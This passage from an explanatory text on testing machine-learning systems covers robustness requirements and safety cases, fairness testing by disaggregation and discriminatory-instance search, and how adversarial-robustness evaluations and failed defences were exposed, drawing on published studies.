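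The answers depend on how the system is used. The table compares two invented systems. One grades the damage in photographs that customers send to a car insurer, and the other reads speed limit signs through a car's camera.

| Decision | Insurer's photo grader | Car's sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes count | Any edit to the pixel values | Fog, frost, low sun, dirt on the lens |
| How large | At most 8/255 per value | Up to the point where drivers start to misread signs |
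| What must stay the same | "Minor damage" must not become "severe damage" | The speed limit |
| For which inputs | At least 95% of 5,000 photographs from past claims | Signs within 50 metres, by day, in one country |
| Who chooses the changes | A customer who wants a larger payment | Nobody |

The last row has the most influence on the others. The insurer's requirement has to cover the worst change within the limit, because a customer may search for it, whereas the car maker can set a maximum error rate over realistic conditions. The insurer requires robustness for 95% of photographs, not all, because some will always be too close to a point where the model's answer changes.

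### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can change and wants. The insurer's customer can edit the file but cannot see the model's parameters, and may get only a few attempts before someone notices. An employee with a copy of the model could calculate the best change directly.

A strict requirement that no harmful change exists within the budget covers both of these people. The insurer could also write a weaker requirement, such as that nobody without access to the parameters shall succeed within 20 uploads. This is easier to meet but offers no protection if the parameters leak.

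Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, recommends borrowing threat modelling from information security and doing it after a first design review, because the list of threats to a system that hasn't been designed yet is too long to be useful. Some security engineers prefer the opposite order. He also lists attacks that a limit on pixel changes does not address, such as corrupting the training data, sending inputs designed to make the model waste time and energy, and extracting private information from the model. A local robustness requirement therefore covers only one kind of attack.

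### Why a pixel budget is hard to justify

It's easy to check that no pixel changes by more than ε, but much harder to justify setting ε to 8/255 rather than 4/255 or 20/255.

The budget is a poor measure of whether a change matters. Darkening a whole photograph by 20 steps out of 255 exceeds it, although most people would see the same picture. But if a faint spot on an X-ray is only six steps brighter than the surrounding tissue, an attacker could erase the spot without exceeding the budget. The correct diagnosis would then change, and a model that kept its original answer, as local robustness requires, would be wrong.

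A safety engineer would want to derive the limit from a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that this step is missing even for ordinary accuracy figures. They quote a proposed safety argument that starts with a limit on crashes per million miles and ends with the claim that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of images. The argument does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

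Their remedy is to describe which mistakes are dangerous, and when. One of their examples is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Missing the oncoming vehicle in a single video frame may do no harm, while missing it in a long enough run of frames will cause a crash. They call the combination of a risky scenario and a harmful sequence of mistakes a hazardous misperception pattern. The crash rate from one pattern is then roughly

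rate of the scenario × chance of the harmful mistakes × chance that they end in a crash

Suppose a car makes one such turn an hour, half of the harmful sequences end in a crash, and the developers accept one crash from this cause every 10 million hours. The camera software may then make the harmful mistakes in at most one of every 5 million turns.

A pixel budget doesn't fit into this calculation because it applies to single images, whereas the danger comes from sequences. Also, no one knows how often a harmful change of up to 8/255 would occur on the road, and if an attacker chooses the changes, their natural frequency is irrelevant. The budget is easier to justify for the insurer, because a customer can edit every pixel but an employee may also look at the photograph. The insurer would still need to find out how large an edit its employees overlook.

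### Using human vision as the limit

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how much an image can change without affecting people's decisions. They require that changes within that limit not affect the machine's decisions either.

They first needed a scale that works for different kinds of change. They used a published score called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information an altered image keeps. It equals 1 when nothing is lost. They defined

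visual change = 1 − VIF

and set it to 0 when people cannot see the alteration or when it improves the picture. A visual change near 1 means that little of the original information is left.

Hu and colleagues chose the alterations by starting from a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries, leaving out those that a change to a single image could not represent. Two software libraries offered 50 image transformations, of which 45 matched an entry on the checklist and 31 could also vary smoothly in strength. The researchers tested eight of those 31.

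About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then had to choose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. This gave 80,000 answers across all the transformations. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much the image had visibly changed and looked for the point where people's performance became significantly worse.

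They wrote two kinds of requirement. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on altered images, within the range people tolerate, as it is on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model to keep its original answer as often across the whole tolerated range as it does for the most lightly altered images. The second kind needs no correct labels, so engineers can check it on unlabelled images.

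| Transformation | Correctness limit | Prediction limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives slightly different limits, 0.80 and 0.86.) The requirements for frost are therefore that the model's accuracy shall not fall for any visual change up to 0.84, and that the share of its answers that stay the same shall not fall for any change up to 0.91. These are large changes. People recognised cars through much heavier blur and frost than a pixel budget would allow.

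### What the check of 13 models showed

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers that other researchers had trained, several of them specifically to cope with distorted images. None met the requirements with 95% confidence.

The failures were small on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, where accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points within the tolerated range. On the tiny, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, for which Hu and colleagues had measured separate human limits, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Some ImageNet models kept their answers slightly more often than required, but not by enough to rule out chance.

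Part of the reason that no model passed is the pass rule itself, which is

drop in accuracy + 1.645 × standard deviation of the estimate ≤ 0

For ResNet50, a well-known network, the drop under random noise was 0.0045 and the standard deviation was 0.0061, so the total was 0.0145 and the network failed. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have had to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. A model that did equally well on both would usually fail. An engineer who adopts the method should add a tolerance, such as one point. The ImageNet models would then look much better than "none of 13" suggests.

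The human limits have weaknesses too. They depend on the size of the study, because with fewer participants a decline in performance has to be larger to be statistically significant, which widens the tolerated range. They also apply only to one task and one kind of picture. For example, the correctness limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A company building a pedestrian detector would have to run its own experiment with pictures from its own cameras, although Hu and colleagues found that the results carry over to new pictures of the same kind.

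The method doesn't cover deliberate attacks either. The check randomly samples alterations within the tolerated range and measures the average result, so a model could pass even if a deliberately chosen alteration of the same visual size would cause an error.

### Can anyone write requirements for a task they cannot define?

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that engineers use machine learning for vision because they cannot specify the task. On this view, a requirement for a learned model is either too vague to check or so precise that engineers could have written an ordinary program instead.

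A person can specify part of a task without being able to specify all of it. For example, they can require that a system that recognises a car still recognise it when frost covers the windscreen, without having to define "car".

Partial requirements leave gaps. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 classified only one of three original pictures correctly. It also classified a third of the brightened and darkened versions correctly, so it satisfied correctness-preservation. The requirement therefore needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy.

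The objection is still partly right because nobody can list every change that matters. Hu and colleagues tested eight transformations from a checklist with hundreds of entries, and the checklist includes only what experts thought of. Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting the conditions in which the system may operate. For example, a car that drives only by day doesn't need a requirement for headlight glare at night.

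### Following one requirement through a safety case

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Engineers define it near the start of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a program that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

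They followed AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and testing it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the six stages together require 34 documents, datasets and other items.

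The SMIRK team began with a workshop, where they identified two hazards. The program might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which the team called ghost braking. That could be fatal too, and the driver would have almost no chance to prevent it.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads with clear markings, by day, in clear weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK's robustness requirements do not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

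The first hazard led the team to require that SMIRK identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80-metre range in several of the requirements. The team then added four robustness requirements and some numerical ones, including a 7% limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres. One of the robustness requirements, which reviewers added during a formal inspection, is that SMIRK shall identify pedestrians within 50 metres "irrespective of their appearance".

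This requirement leads to another for the data: the images must include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. In a simulator that list is short, and the team used eight figures: three women and three men in different clothes, a child and a male road worker. Each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. The team trained the model on only three of the figures and kept one woman, the child and the road worker for the final check, which therefore tested the model on figures whose appearance was new to it. Engineers who had not developed the model led the check.

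SMIRK missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, well under the limit of 7%. For the child, the figure was 0.8%.

The detailed results, however, differ widely between pedestrians. To prevent ghost braking, SMIRK has a second network that rejects anything unlike the training images. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 0.21% to 0.015% of images, and without it SMIRK would have exceeded its limit of 0.1%. But it also rejected many images of the road worker. Over all distances, the number of images in which SMIRK missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, or 3.8% of the total, compared with 0.13% for the woman. This 30-fold difference is hard to reconcile with "irrespective of their appearance", but SMIRK passed because the numerical limit applied to all pedestrians together. A maximum gap between types of pedestrian, like the one in the call-centre requirement, would have revealed the problem.

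The last stage tested the whole system. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian had started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, that represented harmless objects.

The case is valuable because anyone can trace each requirement back to a hazard and forward to a test result, which reveals the problem with the road worker. Its numbers have a weaker basis. The team took one of them, a required accuracy of 93%, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that it worked for SMIRK, rather than calculating it from an acceptable number of accidents. Salay and colleagues had described this gap a year earlier. The team also left out deliberate attacks because the car safety standard it followed, ISO 21448, excludes them.

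### Attaching conditions to each requirement

Another of SMIRK's robustness requirements refers to "all situations" within an operational design domain, which is hard to test because nobody has listed the situations. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose listing them and attaching them to the performance requirements. They argue that robustness shouldn't be a separate requirement, since it only describes the conditions under which the performance has to hold.

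Their example requires the software to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, "under all conditions defined in" a numbered row of a table. The first row describes a camera with no faults from use, and the third describes one with a light scratch on the lens. Experts draw up the table by listing factors that can degrade the picture, from faulty assembly and ageing to dirt and bad light, and giving each a few levels, such as "normal", "low" and "high". They then remove combinations that make no sense.

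An engineer can see at once which conditions a test has covered or missed, but the number of rows is a problem. The proposal sorts the factors into five groups, which have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. Considering one group at a time gives 252 rows, but combining the groups freely would give about 81 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave it to future work to decide which rows matter most, and they have not yet tried the method on a real system. Their list also includes "malicious attacks" as a single true-or-false factor, which is far too coarse to describe an attacker, whose knowledge and means need a separate threat model.

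### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act will make robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, and must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name, and tampering with training data.

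Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that "robustness" in Article 15 of the Act covers unintended problems such as noise or a new type of X-ray machine, while "cybersecurity" covers deliberate attacks. The duty to ensure what researchers call adversarial robustness therefore falls mostly under cybersecurity. The wording also suggests a slightly lower standard for attacks, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues think this may be because developers have less control over what attackers do.

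Article 15 gives no perturbation budget, error rate or test method. According to Nolte and colleagues, the appropriate level of robustness depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and some remaining risk is acceptable. They add that the duty applies to the whole system, so a developer can't meet it just by showing that the model is robust. Backup plans count towards compliance, and a design like the commercial cars' memory for signs presumably would too.

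In one sentence on bias, the article requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become future inputs, as happened in the police patrol example.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of the available methods, and Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods. Part 2 has criteria for four properties, one of which, stability, is close to local robustness. According to its introduction, checking a requirement can yield a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

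The third part covers statistical methods and is the most useful for writing requirements. The draft from ISO (2025) requires developers to set robustness objectives and measures at the start of a project. They must specify the changes the system should withstand, and should describe how strong these can be and justify the choice. They must also set and explain pass thresholds no later than the design stage. They then have to test the changes separately and in meaningful combinations, and keep checking against the same thresholds once the system is in use. The draft also recommends a new check when a network moves to different hardware, because different rounding can affect its robustness. In June 2026, ISO still listed this part as a draft, with voting closed.

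The draft separates robustness within the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is a problem within the domain, while an Austrian speaker is outside it. The draft also counts a change in who uses the system as a robustness concern. If developers designed the recogniser for equal numbers of men and women but 80% of its users are men, its average performance may change. A requirement that set a separate limit for each sex would still hold.

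## How is a model tested for bias?

To check a separate limit for each group, a tester can use disaggregated evaluation, which means running the model on labelled examples as usual, then calculating separate error rates for women, men, each ethnic group and so on. Combinations of characteristics matter too, because a breakdown by only one can hide a gap. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had several language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. Comparing only Black and White candidates would have averaged the lower scores for Black men with the higher scores for women.

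### Small groups and wide margins

Suppose a model errs on 10 of the 100 people in a group. A standard approximation for the 95% interval around a measured rate p, with n people, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 10% ± 5.9%

If a model errs on 10 of 100 people in one group, the group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. Methods that work better for small counts give roughly 5% to 18%. If the model errs on 15 of 100 people in another group, the measured gap is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the tester can't tell which group has the higher true error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 10% and 15%, the tester would need about 680 people per group.

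The approximation breaks down when the model makes no errors, because the margin shrinks to zero. The tester can instead find the error rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With 95% confidence, 300 passes in a row rule out an error rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 consecutive passes. The tests also have to be independent, because testing 300 versions of one résumé shows little about how the model treats other people's.

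Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups. If a tester compares each group with everyone else at the usual 5% significance level, a model with equal error rates throughout will still produce two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is about 87% if the comparisons are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 40, but this makes each margin of error about 1.65 times as wide, so the tester needs 2.7 times as many people for the same precision. It's often more practical to pick out the groups with the worst results in a first round and then test those on new data, because the worst of 40 results is usually partly due to chance.

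The choice of groups can even reverse a conclusion, an effect known as Simpson's paradox, which Maghool and Ceravolo mention as a risk in testing for bias. Suppose a diagnostic model has these error rates at two clinics:

| | Clinic with a new scanner | Clinic with an old scanner | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 5% of 900 patients | 20% of 100 patients | 6.5% |
| Group b | 4% of 100 patients | 18% of 900 patients | 16.6% |

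Group b has the lower error rate at each clinic but a much higher one overall, because most of its members go to the clinic with the old scanner. The higher overall rate still harms those patients, but the breakdown by clinic suggests that a new scanner would help them more than a new model.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

Many organisations have no record of people's race or disability. They can ask a sample of people to volunteer the information, although those who answer may differ from those who don't. In the United States, lenders and regulators have often estimated race from surnames and addresses instead.

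Suppose such an estimate is right for 80% of people in each of two equally large groups, and a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other. The approval rate among people the estimate places in the favoured group is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%. Among the rest it is 54%, so the 20-point gap appears to be only 12 points. This assumes that the estimate's mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) showed that the method can also exaggerate a gap, for instance when people's addresses are related to both their race and their chance of approval.

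A tester who can change the protected attribute in the model's input can submit the same person's data twice, changing only that attribute, and compare the decisions. This test doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group.

### Searching for discriminatory instances

An input is a discriminatory instance if the model's decision changes when only the protected attributes change. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, explain how group averages can miss such cases. Suppose a bank lends to a random 30% of one racial group and to the 30% of another group who have the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but many applicants would get a different decision if their race changed.

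Galhotra and colleagues' tool, Themis, generates random applicants from a list of permitted values, changes the protected attribute and measures how often the decision changes. They ran it on 20 programs, 12 of them from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. The techniques meant to remove discrimination failed in many situations, at worst discriminating against 98% of one part of the input space.

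Random sampling gives an estimate with a margin of error, but only for the population the tester samples from. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a bank may care only about people who resemble its customers. A fault that affects many possible applicants may affect few people in that group, or the reverse.

Random sampling is also inefficient when discriminatory instances are rare. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes a later tool, Aequitas, which samples at random until it finds some discriminatory instances. Aequitas then makes small changes to their other attributes, because similar instances are often discriminatory too.

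Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, replaced the guesswork with gradients, which attackers use to find adversarial examples. Their method, which they first published in 2020, works as follows:

1. Take a real record from the data.
2. Create "twins" by trying every other value of the protected attribute. If a twin gets a different decision, the record is a discriminatory instance and the search stops.
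3. Otherwise, keep the twin whose score differs most from the original's.
4. Calculate the gradient for both people. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, change that attribute by one unit in that direction for both of them.
5. Move any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value, and return to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

Suppose the model approves anyone who scores above 0.50. It approves both a man who scores 0.70 and his female twin, who scores 0.62. If the search keeps changing the same details for both, their scores might fall to 0.54 and 0.46, and the model would reject only the woman. Step 3 matters because twins with almost equal scores would probably cross the cut-off together.

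After finding a discriminatory instance, a pair of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute but get different decisions, the method searches for others nearby. It makes small random changes to both inputs, mostly to attributes that barely affect the score, so that the pair stays on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues tested a network that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the test for discrimination by sex, Aequitas generated 32,148 different profiles and found 2,930 discriminatory instances, while the gradient method generated 259,227 and found 47,644. Across six such tests on three datasets, discriminatory instances made up an average of 18.2% of the profiles from Aequitas and 40.9% of those from the gradient method. These rates don't show how many real people the network would treat differently, because they cover only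 generated profiles.

Calculating gradients requires access to the model's parameters, but a tester without that access can estimate the gradients by altering inputs slightly and recording how the output changes. *MAFT* (2024) reports that a search using estimated gradients matched EIDIG, a leading method that uses calculated ones.

### People who could not exist

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the search started from a man whose native country was missing from the data. The software stored the missing value as code 100. The search lowered the code by one, and the range rule then changed it to 39, the highest code for a real country. The man was therefore assigned a native country because of how the software stores missing values.

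The range rule checks each value separately, so it also allows impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan to a 10-year-old. A developer can reasonably ignore a fault that affects only people who could not exist, and a large count of such faults may misrepresent how fair the model is.

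Xiao and colleagues address this by searching among realistic people from the start. They use a generator, a neural network trained to turn lists of random numbers into records that resemble the real data. They generate many records, collect the model's decisions, and fit a flat boundary in the space of random numbers between the lists that lead to approval and the lists that lead to rejection. They then move new random points to this boundary, add a candidate on each side of it, and check whether changing the protected attribute in the resulting records changes the decision.

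On average, Xiao and colleagues' method found 9.42 times as many discriminatory instances as six earlier methods and scored 19.65% better on naturalness. They measured naturalness by how closely the generated records matched the original data statistically, so a set of records can score well overall and still include some implausible people. The generator may also produce poor records for groups that are scarce in the data, which are often the groups a tester most wants to check.

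Changing only the protected attribute can create an impossible person. If a record lists a man as "husband", changing just his sex produces a female husband. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore also change "husband" to "wife". They acknowledge that for real datasets, perhaps nobody knows all such dependencies.

### Rules that show where the violations are

A developer can't tell from a list of 47,644 discriminatory instances what they have in common. Akash and colleagues label each pair of twins "fair" if both get the same decision and "unfair" if they don't. They train a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label. Each path through the tree that ends in "unfair" is a rule describing where violations occur. They call the results fairness invariants, after the conditions programmers use to prove properties of loops.

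One test used a small, invented hiring program. The program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus five. It doesn't use the applicant's ethnicity, but in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group makes a person's college rank five places worse. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience from the 16th-ranked college is hired, because 13 is more than 11. If the same applicant belonged to the disadvantaged group, they would have gone to the 21st-ranked college and would need more than 16 years of experience.

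Of 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 would have received a different decision if they had belonged to the other group. The method produced 97 rules that covered 98% of these applicants. The broadest rule covered 301 applicants with 12 to 15 years of experience from colleges ranked roughly 15th to 17th. In that range, a difference of five places in the college ranking can decide the outcome.

The rules identified the cause in five of six small programs whose logic the researchers knew. In the sixth, they covered only 53% of the violations. Neural networks were harder. For 12 networks trained on census data, the rules covered between 41% and 84% of the discriminatory instances that a search had found. Each network needed more than 430 rules with an average of at least 14 conditions, far too much for a person to take in. But some individual rules were useful. For one network, a rule with two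 conditions covered 58% of the instances.

Akash and colleagues also used the rules as a filter that withholds the automatic decision and passes the case to a person. In the hiring program, the filter cut the number of discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2, but it also withheld decisions on 2,670 applicants whom the program would have treated fairly. For the first census network, discriminatory instances fell from 7,173 to 4,111, and the filter withheld 1,323 fair decisions. The filter helps only if the people who review these cases are fairer than the program, which the study did not test.

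### Swapping names in text

A metamorphic relation is a rule linking the outputs for two related inputs, so a tester can check it without knowing the correct answer to either. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In one of its examples, a program that judges whether a film review is positive should give the same answer for "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent".

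To test a model for bias, a tester changes a name, a pronoun or the name of a group in the input and checks that the model's decision stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with two classifiers that label Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless. When they replaced the ethnic term in 1,000 comments with others, the first classifier changed its label for 117 comments and the second for 52.

A changed answer indicates bias only if the answer should have stayed the same. A doctor's advice on abdominal pain may rightly depend on whether the patient could be pregnant, so a different answer after a change from "he" to "she" isn't necessarily a fault. Automatic rewording can also change more than the tester intended. Zhang and colleagues' software looked up near-synonyms for "Jews", and its list included "Christians", "Nazis" and "Germans". If the label changes after such a replacement, the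 new meaning may be the reason.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen even with settings that should remove the randomness. A tester therefore needs to know how often decisions change when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model reverses its decision on 8% of 1,000 résumés when the tester resubmits them unchanged, and on 10% when the tester changes the name from a typically White to a typically Black one. Most of the 100 reversals after the name change are probably noise, so their direction is more informative than their number. If 60 favour the White name and 40 the Black name, the net gap is 2 percentage points. If names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

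Free-text answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI varied the name of the person using ChatGPT and used another language model to check the differences between answers for harmful stereotypes. Fewer than 1% of the name-based differences were classified as harmful. The model's ratings matched human ratings less often for race than for gender, so the figure for race is less reliable.

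The wording of the prompt can affect bias more than the choice of model. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points after adding realistic details about the employer, which were larger than any Gao and colleagues measured across 14 models. An employer should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use. The test should include several names per group, because a single name may also suggest a person's age or social class.

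### Language models against established methods

Some engineers now write out a table row as a sentence and ask a language model for the decision, instead of training a small classifier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared the two approaches on six fairness tasks, which involved predicting income, reoffending and missed credit payments. They tested eight established methods for reducing bias in ordinary classifiers and eight that change the prompt given to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, mostly by choosing which 16 solved examples to include.

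The established methods had higher average accuracy on all six tasks, and their fairness gaps were 48% to 60% smaller on average, depending on the measure. The largest difference was in the COMPAS data on reoffending. Without correction, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini correctly identified defendants who would not reoffend differed by 77.8 percentage points between racial groups, compared with 23.6 points for ordinary classifiers. After correction, the average gap was 49.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.5 points for ordinary classifiers.

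Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and three other stronger models, but only on the income data. The established methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Training GPT-4o-mini and a small open model on the full dataset closed much of the gap, but neither was significantly fairer than the established methods on any task. All of these language models are now at least a generation old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

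The study also shows how the choice of test data can make a model look fairer. Earlier studies with good results for language models typically used test sets with equal numbers from each group and of each outcome. Li and colleagues compared such a set of 512 people with 512 people drawn at random from the income data. The average racial gap in favourable predictions was 5.7 points on the balanced set and 11.5 on the random one. Part of this increase is unavoidable because high incomes are more common among White people in the data, so even a perfect model would have a gap on the random set.

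The gap in recognising high earners also grew, from 9.0 to 17.2 points. Different proportions of high earners can't explain the increase, but small numbers might. The balanced set has 128 high earners in each racial group, whereas a random set of 512 has only about 11 who are not White. Li and colleagues record every gap as a positive number, whichever group is ahead, so chance differences don't cancel out. With only 11 high earners in one group, a model that recognises 65% of high earners in both groups would still show an average gap of about 11 points. The random set is closer to real use, but it's too small to measure this gap well.

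### What a passed test leaves open

Fairness testing can find discriminatory instances but, as *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) notes, can't prove that none exist. If random tests find none, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, such as 1% after 300 tests. This limit doesn't apply to a gradient-guided search, because the people it generates are not a random sample. A long guided search that finds nothing is still good evidence that discriminatory instances are hard to find, provided that the same search finds the faults in models known to have them.

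A model that relies on proxies can also pass a test that changes only the protected attribute. In Akash and colleagues' hiring program, changing only the recorded ethnicity would have no effect. The 2,250 violations appeared only because the researchers also moved each twin's college rank by five places. They could do this because the simulation's code specifies how ethnicity affects college rank. For real people, nobody knows the size of that effect. Group membership can also affect where people live, what they earn and how a manager describes their work, and none of this changes when a tester swaps the name on a résumé.

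The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* that no one can change a person's race while holding the rest of that person's life fixed. On this view, swapping the names on job applications measures how a model responds to names, not racial discrimination as a whole. The test can still be useful, because a model that rejects people for their names needs correcting whether or not the theory is right. To find out how the model affects real groups, the employer also has to compare the outcomes of real applicants.

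## How is a model tested for adversarial sensitivity?

A tester attacks the model and counts the inputs that it still classifies correctly. The aim is to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model gives the right answer under every change within the perturbation budget. For n inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × number of inputs with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

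No attack can try every perturbation δ, so it may miss a harmful one. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and adding another attack can lower the measured score but not raise it.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives these scores for one defended network on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

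| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.36% |
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 60.44% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 52.70% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 51.07% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, 30 steps | 52.22% |
| Worst result for each image from the rows above | 49.73% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | 48.10% |

A tester who stopped after the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 12 percentage points. The figure in the worst-result row is lower than the figure for any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images.

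Weak attacks can also rank models incorrectly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists scores for published networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 4/255. Under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, one network scored 48.4% and another 46.0%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the first network scored slightly lower than the second, with 42.4% compared to 43.1%.

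### Defences that failed

Many defences have looked strong only because the attacks used to test them could not work. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the network. Values of 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The network may still be as fragile as before, because adding 0.031 to 0.52 takes it past 0.55, and it then rounds to 0.6.

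Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found obfuscated gradients in seven of nine defences from a leading conference, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. For steps like rounding, they ran the real defence forwards but replaced the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Where a defence made random changes to the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

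An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Researchers who proposed new defences began to report adaptive attacks on them, but these were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that broke 13 more published defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

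The same mistakes have continued. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Kassis and colleagues examined defences that use an image generator to clean each input before it is classified. Earlier tests had calculated the gradients through the generator incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outputs. When both errors were corrected, the defences' apparent robustness collapsed.

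These failures suggest some rules for a sound test:

1. Assume that the attacker knows the defence, and attack the complete system, including any step that cleans or rejects inputs.
2. Find a smooth stand-in for any step without a useful gradient. If the defence is random, average over many draws (Talluri suggests at least 50).
3. Add steps and restarts until the score stops falling.
4. Raise the budget until the attacker could turn every image plain grey. Accuracy should by then be no better than guessing, so if it is, the attack is faulty.
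5. Run an attack that doesn't use gradients, and try adversarial examples made for a similar model. If either beats the gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading.

Applying the fifth rule exposed a problem with a defence that added a component based on differential equations to an existing network. The defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench, but 64.20% once testers also tried adversarial examples made for the original network. A model that passes all five checks can still have weaknesses that nobody has thought to attack.

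### AutoAttack and RobustBench

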